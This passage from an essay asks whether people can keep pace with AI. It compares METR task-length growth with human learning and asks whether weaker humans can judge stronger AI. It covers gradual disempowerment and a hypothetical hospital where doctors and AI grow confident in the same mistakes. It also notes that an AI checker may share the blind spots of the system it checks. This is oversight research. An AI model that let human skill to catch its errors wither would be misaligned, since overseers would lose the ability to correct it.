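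At that pace, the length of tasks grows about eightfold in a year. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth in a year, but METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show whether the pace has held since the spring.

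The 0.7 standard deviations and the eightfold increase measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people have lost. A standard deviation describes how a person compares with other people on one test. If everyone in a class received the same excellent tutoring, they would all know more, but nobody's percentile would change. METR's figure describes how long tasks, mostly in software, can get before a model usually fails at them. A model that moves from two-hour to four-hour tasks hasn't become twice as good at a forecast it could already make. The bakery owner isn't limited to tasks she can finish in a day either, since she spent months planning and opening a shop.

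To subtract one rate from the other, we would need to give people and AI the same test over several years, as chess ratings roughly do. Then

next year's gap = this year's gap + AI's gain − person's gain

and the gap narrows only if the person gains more than the AI does. In chess she doesn't, because perfect play lies far above anything people can reach and programs still have room to improve.

Many everyday tasks have a lower ceiling. Suppose no person or AI can predict more than 92% of the cafés' payments, because owners fall ill and ovens break. An agent that gets 90% right can gain only two more points, while the owner at 70% can gain 22. She could narrow the output gap to a few points and keep it there however often the agent is upgraded. The same is true of subtracting fractions, which most adults can learn to do almost perfectly. So people can catch up on some tasks, but catching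 up tends to be worth least on these, because the AI does them reliably.

### Can people judge work they couldn't do?

Shin and colleagues point out that a program no stronger than the players couldn't judge their moves with any authority. By the same reasoning, someone weaker than an AI would struggle to judge its work.

However, checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. The grandmasters missed most of AlphaZero's plans but could follow them once they saw the moves. One called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But the grandmasters knew that the plans came from a much stronger player, which may have made them more inclined to admire what they saw. To test their judgment, the researchers would have had to mix in faulty plans and ask which ones worked.

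People can also judge a stronger AI when they know something it doesn't. That never happens in chess, because the program can see the whole board. If the bakery owner has heard that a café is about to close, she can reject a forecast that assumes the café will pay, even if the agent is generally better at forecasting. Teaching helps by showing her which of the things she knows matter to the forecast. But her advantage will shrink if the agent reads her messages and listens to her calls.

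### Does it matter if the gap stays open?

People who want AI to augment human ability would say it is a mistake to compare the owner with the agent. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart treated a person and her tools, methods and training as one system, and wanted to improve what that system could do. On this view, it doesn't matter that Stockfish beats Carlsen, as long as Carlsen with Stockfish understands more chess than he did before.

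Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, distinguish between using AI as an oracle that answers questions and using it to give people new ways of thinking that they eventually make their own. One of their examples is a tool that lets a designer adjust a whole typeface with a few controls, such as how bold it is. For the bakery owner, the equivalent might be a slider that moves the cafés' payment dates and shows how her lowest balance changes. After a few months, she might be able to picture the result without the slider. Carter and Nielsen offer examples and an argument but do not test what people can do once the tool is gone, so experiments are still needed to study the dependence gap.

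Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more commercial case in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He wants everyone to have an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, including becoming the person they want to be. He contrasts this with a future in which a few organisations use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and everyone else lives on handouts. If each person has her own superintelligence, the output gap between her and AI no longer leaves her without power. But she would depend on a supplier such as Meta, and the essay doesn't explain what she could do if that company raised the price or withdrew the service.

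In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that helping individuals is enough. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seizes power.

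This is a serious challenge to the skill-building agent. The owner might become an excellent forecaster and still lose influence, because the bank's AI no longer needs to discuss her forecast with her. Teaching her to forecast doesn't make anyone else need her skill. The teaching may still help, since people who understand their own affairs are better able to notice that they are losing control and to object, but they would need laws and votes as well as skill to do so.

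*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* draws on this work to argue that developers should build human agency into the structure of AI systems. It describes an imagined hospital in which junior radiologists learn from scans that AI has already marked, while senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, the AI learns from their confirmations, and both become more confident in the same mistakes. Part of the problem is that developers can change a model in days, while people need weeks or years to build new skills.

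Developers could act on this argument by treating human skill as a constraint on an agent's design rather than as one goal among several. If a developer only gives some weight to users' skill, a large enough gain in speed or accuracy will outweigh it. Under a constraint, the developer would have to show, before releasing an upgrade, that users still catch a certain share of planted mistakes. That would delay some upgrades, even for users who don't want to learn and never asked for the protection. The constraint makes more sense for radiology than for a bakery's accounts, because mistakes in radiology can do more serious harm.

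Others expect machines to take over judgment as well, which would eventually make such a constraint pointless. In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind (2015) argue that whether machines can exercise judgment is the wrong question. People want an expert's judgment because they face uncertainty, and a machine may reduce that uncertainty in some other way. The game of Go supports their argument, since professionals once relied on experience to judge who was ahead in a complicated position and now look at a program's estimate.

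If they are right about forecasts too, the owner could have a second AI check the first one's work, and it might catch more mistakes than she would. But two systems that learned from similar data may miss the same things, as in the imagined hospital. She would also need a reason to trust the checker, such as a record of how often its warnings were right, and enough understanding of cash flow to read that record. Even with an accurate forecast, she would still have to decide whether a second shop is worth a year of working weekends.
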